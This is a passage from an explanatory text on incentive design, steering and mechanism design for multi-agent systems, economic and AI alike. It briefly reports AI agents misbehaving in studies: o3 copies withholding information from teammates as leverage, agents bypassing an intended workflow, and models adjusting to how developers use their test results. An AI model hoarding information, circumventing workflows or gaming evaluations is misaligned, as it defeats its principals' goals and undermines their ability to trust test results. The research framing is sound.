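To compute a difference reward, the designer has to work out what would have happened without each agent, which requires a model of the whole system. The reward also gives the agents no new information, so a convoy that received it would still not know whether the other convoy was on the road.

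### Ten agents told to cooperate

In the cases so far, the agents actually had the common goal. In practice, designers often just state the goal in the agents' instructions. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested how well this works when agents lose nothing by helping.

Ten copies of one model worked in a simulated company for 20 rounds. At the start, 100 pieces of information were spread across the agents, and a public directory showed who held what. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces. Agents could send any number of requests and pieces in a turn for free, and a sender kept its own copy. Their instructions were to maximize the company's total revenue and to cooperate. However, an agent's own revenue, which all the others could see, came only from the tasks it submitted itself.

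The best strategy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever anyone asks for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task takes two rounds this way, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent all the requests, and the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. In a third experiment, the agents handled both sides, but the sender was paid $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The table shows the number of completed tasks as a percentage of the number completed under perfect play.

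| Model | No help | Requests automated | Answers automated | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 7 |

OpenAI's o3 did nearly perfectly when software answered the requests, so it understood the task. When its copies had to answer one another, they finished about 34 of a possible 204 tasks. o3's private notes suggest a reason, since about 39% of them mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip." Yadav and colleagues found no such notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

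They group o3-mini with o3 as models that fail mainly because they don't cooperate, but this is less convincing for o3-mini. Its performance fell from 50% to 17% when software sent the requests, and only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding. It still answered about three quarters of the requests. It also failed to submit many tasks for which it already had every piece, which hurts only itself and the group. The volume of automatic requests may simply have overwhelmed it.

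The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, but changed almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent that had really adopted the company's revenue as its goal would have had every reason to share even without the bonus. The bonus works like a crude difference reward. At the start, each piece had only one holder, so a full difference reward would have credited that holder with the whole $10,000 of any task the piece made possible.

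Spelling out the best strategy in the instructions also helped, doubling GPT-5-mini's output and raising o3's by 83% without changing what anyone earned. Hiding the other agents' revenues helped o3-mini by 29% but hurt Claude Sonnet 4 by 15%.

All eight models date from 2025, and newer models seem more willing to help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested pairs of agents running models such as GPT-6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and scored each agent only on its own work. The agents still did each other favors, sometimes by bypassing the intended workflow, so agents that help each other do not necessarily serve the designer's goal.

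Restricting agents' actions can help when their willingness to cooperate isn't enough. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave several users an agent each and had the agents share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse than a single agent serving all the users. Preventing agents from placing an order until they had read their messages rescued more of the failed group orders than rerunning them unchanged.

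### Large teams that succeeded

Agents still struggle when their work is closely connected. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents running older models kept making changes that conflicted with one another and then abandoning them. Those running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by working in separate files. Only those running Claude Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, whether the agents organized themselves, had assigned roles or took orders from a "CEO" agent.

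But teams of agents succeeded on another very large project. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents wrote in 11 days. Anthropic counts 29,500 intermediate theorems in the proof's 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof is 129 pages long.

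The agents' first attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem failed even though they had a common goal. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), the agents lost track of which results depended on which and repeated one another's work. Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform, fixed this with a shared map that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Agents could look up which statements were ready to work on, and each statement had its own file. Anthropic reports that humans wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem. The agents wrote the other statements, checked one another's statements, and proved them.

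Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, achieved the same result with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. One agent led the other 999 and was instructed to divide up the problem. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third of the roughly 6 billion output tokens that the September team needed. But they started with a list of 60 statements that outlined the route, along with 47 results already proved in the earlier project.

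Martin and colleagues also limited the agents' options. Each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access, and a separate program checked every command before it ran. Proofs went to a shared collection, where a grader checked them.

Mathematics suits this way of working because a precise statement contains everything other agents need to know to use a result. They don't need to know how it was proved, just as the users of tin in Hayek's example don't need to know why the price has gone up. The checker also makes trust largely unnecessary, since it rejects a faulty proof whether the agent that wrote it was careless or dishonest. It can't check whether a statement is the right one to prove, so the agents in the September project had to check one another's statements.

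The fantasy game had neither of these advantages. Its parts depended on one another in ways that a short description couldn't capture, and no program could check whether the game was fun. Having a single leader doesn't explain the difference, because the "CEO" teams had one too.

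## Agents who anticipate the designer's decisions

The temperature of a heated room depends on the heat it has already received, but people also respond to what they expect. A family choosing where to live considers next year's tolls as well as today's, and a company considers future taxes before it builds a factory.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued that control theory is the wrong tool for planning an economy because people anticipate the government's decisions. Control theory assumes that a system moves only in response to its current state and to present and past decisions. Under that assumption, a designer's best plan is to choose the best action at each moment, given the current situation and that it will choose later actions in the same way. In an economy, however, people's decisions today depend partly on the policies they expect. Those expectations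 depend on how the government makes decisions, because people can tell, at least roughly, what it will want to do later.

A government that always does what is best at the moment ignores how its decisions affect people who anticipate them, because those people have already acted by the time it decides. It can therefore miss the best outcome even if it understands the economy perfectly, looks far ahead and pursues a goal that everyone accepts.

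### The missing term

Two periods are enough to show the problem. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's decisions in each period, and x₁ and x₂ the people's decisions. Everyone agrees on a social goal S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂), and people behave according to

x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂).

The later policy π₂ appears in the first line because people anticipate it.

Suppose the government waits until the second period and then chooses the best π₂. It can no longer change x₁, so its choice satisfies

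(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A small change in π₂ affects the goal both directly and through what people do in the second period, and at the best π₂ these two effects cancel. Kydland and Prescott call a policy chosen this way "consistent" because the government never wants to depart from it.

A government that could fix π₂ at the start would also count its effect on x₁. The condition for the optimal plan is

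(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the effect of the expected policy on people's early decisions, multiplied by the value to society of a change in those decisions. The bracket is that value, both direct and through the effect of early decisions on later ones. The term is zero if people ignore π₂ in the first period, or if a small change in x₁ makes no difference to society. Otherwise, the government will want to abandon the optimal plan in the second period.

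Patents are an example. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, so a government that did what was best at the moment would cancel the patent. But if inventors expected that, they would put less effort into inventing. The extra term measures this loss, and preventing it is the reason to have patents. Anyone who promises to pay for work is similarly tempted not to pay once the work is done.

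### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott also describe a flood plain that society would prefer to leave empty. Suppose that houses there would bring their owners a net gain of 2 if a dam protected them, and a net loss of 8 from floods if not. The dam would cost taxpayers across the country 5. An empty plain is worth 0. But once the houses stand, the government has to choose between 2 − 5 = −3 with a dam and −8 without one, so it builds the dam. People foresee this and build houses, because they gain 2 while taxpayers pay for the dam, and society ends up at −3.

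Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, identifies two conditions for this kind of trap: people's decisions must depend on the policy they expect, and those decisions must affect others. On the flood plain, the builders' decisions affect others through the tax bill. Stokey adds that the apparent agreement about goals is partly an illusion, because people with similar interests are not a team. The builders would stay away if they shared society's goal, and so counted the full cost of the dam, or if they had to pay for it themselves.

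Builders also have reason to count on a dam only if they expect enough neighbors. The dam improves the result for a full set of houses by 10, from −8 to 2. If people built only half of the houses, it would save 5, which is what it costs, so someone who expects fewer than half has no reason to count on it.

The government could keep the plain empty by credibly refusing to build dams, which is steering, or by banning houses, which is direct control. Either way, society's payoff is 0. A ban requires the government to watch the land and stop anyone who builds. A refusal needs no inspectors, but people have to find it believable enough to deter them. A builder who stands to gain 2 or lose 8 will stay away if he thinks the chance of a refusal is more than one in five. If people build anyway, the government has to accept a payoff of −8 or build the dams.

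Refusing to build a dam also leaves room for cases the government didn't foresee. Suppose someone could build a house on stilts that was worth 1 without a dam. A blanket ban on building would stop them, but refusing to build the dam would not.

The United States has tried such a refusal. Since 1982, the Coastal Barrier Resources Act has ruled out most new federal spending on designated parts of the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, including infrastructure, disaster relief and flood insurance, but it doesn't forbid building there. *Removing development incentives in risky areas promotes climate adaptation* (Druckenmiller, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared these areas with similar ones that officials could have designated in 1982 but didn't. The designated areas had 83% fewer buildings per acre, according to *Fewer Federal Incentives May Help At-Risk Communities Adapt to Climate Change* (2024),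 a summary from the research institution Resources for the Future. Development increased in neighboring areas. In some states it also increased in the designated areas, and the researchers suspect that state and local governments replaced the missing federal money. If so, a designer's refusal may achieve little when someone else provides the funding.

Jakarta's government has proposed a sea wall. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao, 2023) models developers and residents who take flood risk into account. In the model, government protection keeps them on the coast even in the long run, though incentives to move inland reduce the problem.

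### The Lucas critique

Expectations can also make the model a designer uses to predict a policy's effects inaccurate. Lucas pointed out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that equations fitted to past data describe how people behaved under past policies. A new policy changes what people expect and therefore how they behave, so the old equations no longer fit.

One of his examples is a tax credit for investment. Suppose a machine costs $100 and the government refunds $10. Interest is 14% a year and machines lose 15% of their value a year, so using the machine for a year normally costs $29. If firms expect the credit to last forever, it lowers this cost by only $2.90. The buyer saves $10 now, but the machine will sell for less next year because buyers of new machines will still be getting the credit. If firms know the credit will end after a year, the machine keeps its full resale value,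 and the buyer saves $11.40, which is the $10 plus a year's interest.

Now suppose the credit lasts one year at a time and returns after an average of five years without it. While there is no credit, firms have some reason to wait for it, which adds $1.70 to the difference between having the credit and not having it. That difference is then $13.10, about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit. An economist who assumed that firms saw every change as permanent would underestimate the effect of the temporary credit by that factor. Lucas cautions that the factor would probably be smaller if firms needed more than a year to adjust.

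Collecting new data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that repeatedly estimated how firms invest, chose the tax credit that looked best, and then estimated again after firms had adapted. The process usually settled on a policy, but one worse than other simple rules they found. In one case, the first two rounds helped, but the government ended up doing worse than if it had never varied the credit. In another, the economy's swings grew with every round.

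The Lucas critique shows that behavior can shift, but not by how much. *The Lucas critique in practice*, a Federal Reserve working paper, surveyed the articles that cite Lucas and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. Tests of relationships such as the demand for money in Britain went against it. These results suggest that a designer should measure the shift instead of assuming it is large, though they don't refute Lucas's logic. The shift could well be large where agents have much to gain by adapting, as when AI models adjust to how developers will use their test results.

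### Leaders and followers

In game theory, a designer who can commit to a policy in advance is the leader in a Stackelberg game. Like the toll-setter on the two roads, the leader picks the policy γ that maximizes its payoff J(γ, b(γ)), where b(γ) is the follower's best response. On the flood plain, the policy "build a dam if there are houses" leads people to build houses, which gives the designer a payoff of −3. A leader therefore chooses "never build a dam", which leads people to stay away and gives a payoff of 0.

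The difficulty comes when the leader can reconsider. In an ordinary planning problem, the rest of the best plan is still best later on, so an agent acting alone can work backward from the last round. This fails for leaders. As Chatelain and Ralf (2020) point out in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, the control engineers Simaan and Cruz (1973) showed in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games* that the leader's best plan at the start is generally not the best one from a later date. A government that works backward on the flood plain begins with the dam, decides to build it if there are houses, and ends at −3.

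Basar, Haurie and Ricci (1985) recall an example from Simaan and Cruz in which a leader announces only one period's decision at a time and does not necessarily benefit from moving first.

Kydland and Prescott overstated their case when they concluded that control theory could never be made to work for planning an economy of people with rational expectations. Economists now treat the designer's promise as part of the current state of the system, a technique that QuantEcon's *Credible Government Policies* describes. The state of the flood plain would then include both the houses and the promise not to protect them. The designer can then work backward as usual to find the best promise to make, but the calculation doesn't give the designer a reason to keep it.

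### Agents who expect the past to continue

The argument also depends on how people form expectations. Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation, and a simple version from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) shows how much this matters. Suppose that unemployment is 6% when people predict inflation correctly, and that each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point. The government would like 4% unemployment and no inflation, and it tries to minimize

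(unemployment − 4)² + ½ × (inflation)².

If people expect no inflation and get none, the loss is 4. But the government could then cut the loss to 2.67 by creating 1.33% inflation, so people who understand its goal won't expect zero. The only rate at which the government has no reason to surprise them is 2%. At that rate, unemployment is still 6%, and the loss is 6.

If people expect last year's inflation to continue, their expectation becomes part of the state of the system, and control theory applies again. The government can see that surprise inflation this year will raise expectations next year. If it gives each year's loss 95% of the weight of the previous year's, inflation settles at 0.1%, even though the government has made no binding promise.

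Kydland and Prescott accepted that control theory would suit people who don't anticipate the government's decisions, but doubted that there were many. They argued that a change of government can alter expectations before the new government does anything. They admitted that economists still disagreed about whether people's forecasts were rational, but their argument doesn't require perfect forecasts, only that people can partly predict what the government will do.

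### Reputation

A designer that faces the same kind of decision repeatedly may keep its word without any formal commitment. If people have already built on one flood plain, refusing to protect them leaves society at −8 instead of −3, a loss of 5. But if the refusal convinces people to stay off other flood plains, society gains 3 on each, so two empty plains more than make up for the loss, provided that the government doesn't discount the future too heavily. A government that expects to lose the next election has less reason to refuse. Even a patient government can't be sure that refusing will work, because people may go on expecting it to give in.

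Reputation also depends on people being able to see whether the designer kept its word. Stokey compares two ways for a central bank to control inflation: fixing an exchange rate and targeting the growth of the money supply. In the model, the public can see the exchange rate directly but has to infer money growth from inflation, which also moves for other reasons. Bad luck can then look like a broken promise and make the bank lose its reputation. A bank that can bind itself should choose whichever method controls inflation more precisely. One that relies on its reputation may do better with the exchange rate, even if that gives it somewhat less control.

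### Rules and surprises

Kydland and Prescott favored simple rules that the public can easily check. They suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal policy rules that take effect only after two years, which would leave little room for decisions made on the spot.

However, simple rules can't respond to events that nobody foresaw. Suppose a river changes course and threatens an old town. Nobody built there hoping for a dam, so protecting the town doesn't harm incentives. With the same numbers as before, a rule against all dams leaves society worse off by 5 for each such town and better off by 3 for each new flood plain. The rule is therefore beneficial overall only if there are more than five new plains for every three such towns. An exception for old towns would help, but lawmakers can't write one for every unforeseen event.

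In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed, as a compromise, leaving monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the inflation example, a banker who gave inflation twice the weight would lower it from 2% to 1%, with unemployment still at 6%. However, such a banker does less to protect jobs when an unexpected shock hurts the economy.

A rule can also specify a response to changing conditions. In 1993 John Taylor proposed a formula that tells a central bank how to adjust interest rates as inflation and output change. Chatelain and Ralf think its success vindicated control theory, and argue that Lucas, Kydland and Prescott had set back research on such policies by overstating their case. They also quote the economist Alan Blinder, who attributed the inflation of the 1970s to causes such as oil shocks and the Vietnam War, and noted that central bankers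 later brought it down without giving in to the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described. The Royal Swedish Academy gives Kydland and Prescott more credit. It traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to their work and says those reforms were arguably an important factor in the low inflation that followed.

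## Incentives when the designer knows what the agents want

An agent who believes a promise will act on it only if the promised reward is large enough. A designer who knows what each action is worth to the agent can calculate the amount. Suppose a courier can take any of three routes, worth 5, 3 and 0 to him, and the designer wants him to take the third. A bonus of slightly more than 5 for that route will persuade him. A fine of 6 on each of the other two routes will also work, and he will never pay it because he will avoid those routes.

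Bergemann and colleagues give the conditions under which steering through rewards can do everything that direct control could. The designer must know the agent's type, the agent must learn nothing in private before it acts, and rewards must be unlimited. The agent attaches one number to each action and picks the action with the highest number. The designer can raise or lower each number through rewards, so it can make the agent take any action the agent is able to take. They also treat a prohibition as a reward of minus infinity, which makes direct control an extreme kind of incentive.

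A designer that wants one particular action doesn't need to know exactly how much the agent values each option. For example, if a courier can take three routes, a fine of 100 on two of them will steer the courier to the third, unless the courier values one of the fined routes at least 100 more than the third. Exact knowledge of the agent's values matters when the right action depends on something that the agent knows and the designer doesn't.

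### When the agent knows more

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) gives an example in which an agent sees one of two signals and then goes up or down. After the first signal, the agent's payoff is 0 for going up and 7 for going down. After the second, it is 5 for going up and 4 for going down. The designer wants the agent to go up after the first signal and down after the second, but sees only what the agent does. The reward for going up must therefore be at least 7 higher than the reward for going down to get the agent to go up after the first signal, and at least 1 lower to get it to go down after the second. No pair of rewards can meet both conditions, however large the rewards are.

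Bergemann and colleagues give a general test. With two signals, the agent's own payoffs from doing what the designer wants must total at least as much as its payoffs from swapping the two actions. Here the test fails, because the totals are 0 + 4 = 4 and 7 + 5 = 12. With more signals, the same must hold for every cycle of signals in which each signal's action is replaced by the next signal's. Rewards cancel out of these sums because each action earns the same reward whichever signal came before it.

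Better measurement can remove the obstacle, because a designer that can observe exactly what the agent did and the circumstances in which it acted can set a separate reward for every combination and reach the first best. Rewards are useless if the designer can observe neither.

Hidden preferences impose a similar limit. On the two roads, a toll could reserve the narrow road for the quarter of drivers who were in a hurry. No toll or subsidy could reserve it for the other three quarters instead. The narrow road would still be faster, so the hurried drivers would also be willing to pay any charge that the unhurried drivers would accept.

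### Promises that never fall due

Even a designer that knows what the agents want must consider cost if its rewards are limited. Monderer and Tennenholtz study a designer that can only promise payments that depend on what the agents do. It can't fine anyone, forbid anything or change the rules. They assume that agents believe the promises and never choose a dominated action, meaning one that never does better than some other action and sometimes does worse.

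Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hare is worth 3 to a hunter whatever the other does. Stag is worth 4 to each if both hunt it, and 0 to anyone who hunts it alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, but so is both hunting hare. A hunter prefers stag only if he thinks the other is more than 75% likely to hunt it too.

Now the designer promises 4 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag is then worth 4 for certain, and hunting hare is still worth 3, so both agents hunt stag. The designer pays nothing because nobody hunts stag alone.

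Bringing about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma costs the designer more. Two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. The designer can bring about cooperation by promising 1 to each agent if both cooperate and 2 to an agent who cooperates alone.

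| One agent's action | The other's action | Payoff without promises | Payoff with promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

Defecting is now dominated, so both agents cooperate and the designer pays each of them 1, for a total of 2. It can't pay less, because an agent who expected the other to cooperate would then gain by defecting. A designer that could impose fines could avoid these payments, because a fine of 2 for defecting would also make both agents cooperate, and neither would have to pay the fine.

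Monderer and Tennenholtz prove a general formula. Let z be the combination of actions that the designer wants, let Uᵢ(z) be agent i's payoff from it, and let Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) be the agent's payoff if it alone switches to action x. The lowest possible cost is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)].

The designer has to pay each agent the most it could gain by being the only one to depart from z. In an equilibrium no agent can gain this way, so the cost is zero exactly when z is already an equilibrium. Other promised payments, such as the one to the lone hunter, can be large without adding to the cost.

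The formula also gives the total payment needed to maintain a good split of ten drivers between the two roads. With five on each road, a driver on the wide road takes an hour and could cut that to 0.6 hours by switching, saving 0.4 hours. Drivers on the narrow road would gain nothing by switching. A designer that could only make payments would therefore have to pay the equivalent of 5 × 0.4 = 2 hours. A toll equivalent to between 0.4 and 0.5 hours on the narrow road would maintain the same split and raise the equivalent of at least 2 hours.

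Like the refusal to build a dam, a promise of payment must be credible even if the designer never has to pay. Such promises can also encourage collusion. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe two agents choosing between a fast service, worth 6 to an agent who has it alone, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing either service halves its value to each agent. To separate the agents, the designer promises 10 to the first agent if both choose the fast service, and 10 to the second if both choose the slow one. The first agent then does best by choosing the fast service and the second by choosing the slow one. They receive 6 and 4, and the designer pays nothing. But if the agents can share money, both can choose the fast service and split 3 + 3 + 10 = 16. Promises of 2 and 5 would also separate the agents, and would leave them nothing to gain by colluding.

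If a designer will accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard even with two agents, so no known method is reliably fast for large games.

### Agents that learn by trial

Monderer and Tennenholtz's agents can immediately see which actions are dominated, but many real agents, including learning algorithms, learn by trial and error which actions work best. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) study such agents in a repeated game, assuming only that each agent's *regret* grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned by playing its best single action in every round. Many standard learning algorithms keep regret to roughly the square root of the number of rounds, so an agent might have a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

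Without intervention, these learners can settle in a bad equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues simulated a stag hunt from four starting points, and only the learners that began close to the good equilibrium reached it. A designer with unlimited money could pay for the right actions, so the more interesting question is how little it can spend to get them.

A fixed total budget is not enough to guarantee that the designer can steer agents to a better equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues construct two agents that play the worse of two equilibria and leave it only in rounds when the designer's offers make leaving worthwhile. They collect more than 1/2 each time, then return. Once the money runs out, they stay in the bad equilibrium for good. With a budget of 10, they spend at most 120 rounds outside it, however long the game lasts. Their regret stays within the usual limit because in nearly every round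 each agent is doing the best it can given what the other does.

The designer can, however, make its average payment per round as small as it likes. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the target is an equilibrium. In every round, the designer pays a small bonus α to each agent that plays its part, plus 1 if any other agent deviates. Playing its part then earns an agent at least α more than anything else it could do. If the others play their parts, the agent already can't gain by deviating, and the bonus makes playing its part strictly better. If any of them deviate, the extra 1 covers whatever the agent would lose by playing its part.

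Each time an agent strays, it adds at least α to its regret. If its regret over T rounds is at most √T, it can stray at most √T/α times. With two agents, the average payment to each is therefore at most

α + 1/(α√T).

A smaller bonus reduces the payments, but the agents take longer to learn. The best compromise is α = T^(−1/4), which makes the average payment at most 2T^(−1/4). This limit is 0.2 a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.02 a round over 100 million. The limit on the total still rises, from 2,000 to 2 million, so the payments are small only relative to the number of decisions they affect.

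### When the designer sees only what happens

The payment rule above works when each agent makes one choice per round and the designer sees all the choices. In a game with several steps, the designer may see only the moves the agents made, and not what they would have done at points the game didn't reach.

Zhang and colleagues show how much this can matter with a larger stag hunt. In most rounds, one of n hunters, picked at random, chooses alone and gets 1/2 for hare or nothing for stag. With probability 1/(n + 1), all the hunters choose in turn instead. Each gets 1 if they all choose stag, but the first to choose hare ends the round and everyone gets nothing. Hunters can't tell whether they are choosing alone or in turn.

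Suppose that everyone hunts hare. The designer could pay hunters who choose stag when they are alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched to stag. The only other useful promise is to pay a hunter who goes first in the group, chooses stag and sees the next hunter choose hare. The designer would never have to make this payment if everyone hunted stag. But a given hunter is in that position in only one round in n(n + 1), while hare earns him an average of 1/(2(n + 1)) a round. The promised payment must be at least n/2 to outweigh this. With 100 hunters, that is 50 times the largest payoff in the game.

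No fixed cap on a single payment can therefore work in every game. Zhang and colleagues prove that steering becomes possible again if the cap can rise with the number of rounds, T, but they guarantee only that the average payment shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/8). At that rate, cutting the average payment to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many when the designer sees every choice.

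Payments alone also fail for some equilibria in which agents randomize. If two agents gain by matching each other's choices, they may learn to always match, and a designer that wants them to choose at random has to keep paying to prevent this. The designer can solve this by drawing the random choices itself, privately advising each agent which action to take, and steering the agents toward following that advice.

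### Learning the agents' preferences by paying them

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, drop the assumption that the designer knows the agents' payoffs. Their designer learns these payoffs much as a toll-setter would, by adjusting the toll until traffic splits evenly.

Suppose one action is worth 0.7 to an agent and another is worth 0.3. The designer starts by paying 1 for either action. After each round, it lowers the payment for whatever the agent did and raises the payment for the other action. Over time, the payments average about 0.8 and 1.2, which make both actions worth 1.5 in total, and the gap between the payments shows that the agent values the first action 0.4 more. The designer can't learn the absolute values, but it doesn't need them, because only the differences affect what the agent does. Halving the error takes about four times as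 many rounds.

With several agents, the designer studies one agent at a time and pays the others to hold their actions fixed. The designer has to repeat this for every combination of the others' actions. Twenty agents with two actions each have about a million combinations of actions, and any method of learning the whole game needs at least roughly that many rounds. It is an open question whether a designer can steer without learning the whole game.

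Once the designer knows the game, it can work out which outcome is worth paying for, even if the payments never shrink to zero. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a designer that values mutual cooperation at 5 more than mutual defection gains by paying 2 in every round. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that, net of payments, their designer's average payoff approaches that of the best equilibrium it could create with payments and advice. Against some learners, even a designer that knew the game from the start could do no better in the long run.

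*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to games with several steps. The mediator doesn't know the agents' payoffs and sees only the path of play. It learns the payoff differences that matter, computes its preferred equilibrium and steers the agents there. Its average payment shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper tests the method on a stag hunt and small poker games.

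Both methods rely on the designer labeling rounds, and both assume that agents keep their regret low under each label separately. Without labels, what an agent learned under old payments could distort its response to new ones. The limit on regret also rules out agents that persistently give up payoff to mislead the designer and collect larger payments later. The agents assumed here respond to incentives but don't anticipate them, so we can infer little from the results about agents like Kydland and Prescott's, who work out what the designer will do next.

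### Good and bad equilibria

The designer in these studies takes the agents' possible actions as given and adjusts the payoffs of an existing game. Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, call this equilibrium design, as distinct from mechanism design, where the designer writes the rules of the game. A city that charges for driving into its center is doing equilibrium design. According to *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021), some of these problems become trivial with unlimited subsidies, because the designer can pay for any behavior that the game allows.

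In Najib and Perelli's model, the designer has a limited budget at each step and counts what it spends as a loss. Its rewards can depend on what happened earlier. In one example, a robot repeatedly delivers goods through either of two corridors, and the designer wants it to avoid the one under maintenance. A fixed payment for reaching the destination would be the same for either corridor, so the reward has to depend on which one the robot used.

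A game can have several equilibria, and the designer's incentives may improve some of them and not others. Najib and Perelli therefore ask separately whether incentives can improve the best equilibrium by a given amount and whether they can improve the worst. Both problems are computationally hard. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (2023) shows that taxes that change with the course of play are strictly more powerful than fixed taxes if every equilibrium must meet the designer's goal, but not if one is enough.

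A designer achieves *partial implementation* by making the desired outcome one equilibrium among several, and *full implementation* by making it the only equilibrium outcome. In the original stag hunt, partial implementation requires no action from the designer, because both hunting stag is already an equilibrium. However, hunters who expect each other to hunt hare will still hunt hare.

In the prisoner's dilemma, partial implementation may leave the agents' behavior unchanged. Suppose the designer promises each agent 1 if both cooperate, and nothing to an agent who cooperates alone. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one, since an agent who cooperates while the other defects still gets 0 instead of the 1 from defecting. Also promising 2 to a lone cooperator removes the bad equilibrium without adding to the cost. To remove every other equilibrium, the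 designer must pay each agent slightly more than 1 for mutual cooperation, because at exactly 1 an agent who expects the other to cooperate is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

Rewards can also match direct control under full implementation if the designer can pay each agent enough to make the right action best whatever the others do. With smaller rewards, the outcome again depends on which equilibrium the agents play. Bergemann and colleagues mostly study partial implementation and leave full implementation, which could help deter collusion, for future work.

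Multiple equilibria also make good incentives harder to compute. A designer that wants to improve a toll has to predict the equilibrium under the new toll, and solving the game again after every small change is slow. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer and the agents adjust together in small steps, and proves that this process reaches the best incentives for a broad class of games. The proof requires the game to have only one equilibrium. For other games, the paper adds a term to the agents' costs. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) instead trains a program to choose incentives for a family of games, so that the designer doesn't have to start over for each one.

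Some payment rules guarantee a single equilibrium even when the agents' preferences are private. *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei, 2026) describes a rule under which agents request amounts of scarce resources and propose prices for them. Each agent's payment depends on everyone's requests and prices. The only equilibrium allocates the resources in the way that maximizes the agents' total benefit, and the payments add up to zero. The guarantee assumes that each agent's benefit from extra resources falls at a known minimum rate or faster. This assumption excludes an agent who needs a whole machine and has no use for half of one.

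## What no mechanism can achieve when preferences are private

The designers in the last section mostly knew what the agents wanted, or learned it over many rounds from agents that weren't trying to mislead them. A designer that has to decide once, before it has seen the agents act, can only ask them what they want, and they may lie. Economists have proved that this makes some outcomes impossible to achieve, whatever rules the designer sets.

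A *mechanism* specifies what each agent can do or report, and turns those choices into an outcome and payments. In an auction, the bids determine who gets the item and what everyone pays. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* sets out two standards the designer can use to predict what agents will do. A strategy is *dominant* if it is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. In a *Bayesian equilibrium*, each agent's strategy only has to be best on average, given the probabilities of the others' types and the strategies they follow. A dominant strategy is a safer prediction because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the others.

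### Why it is enough to study honest reports

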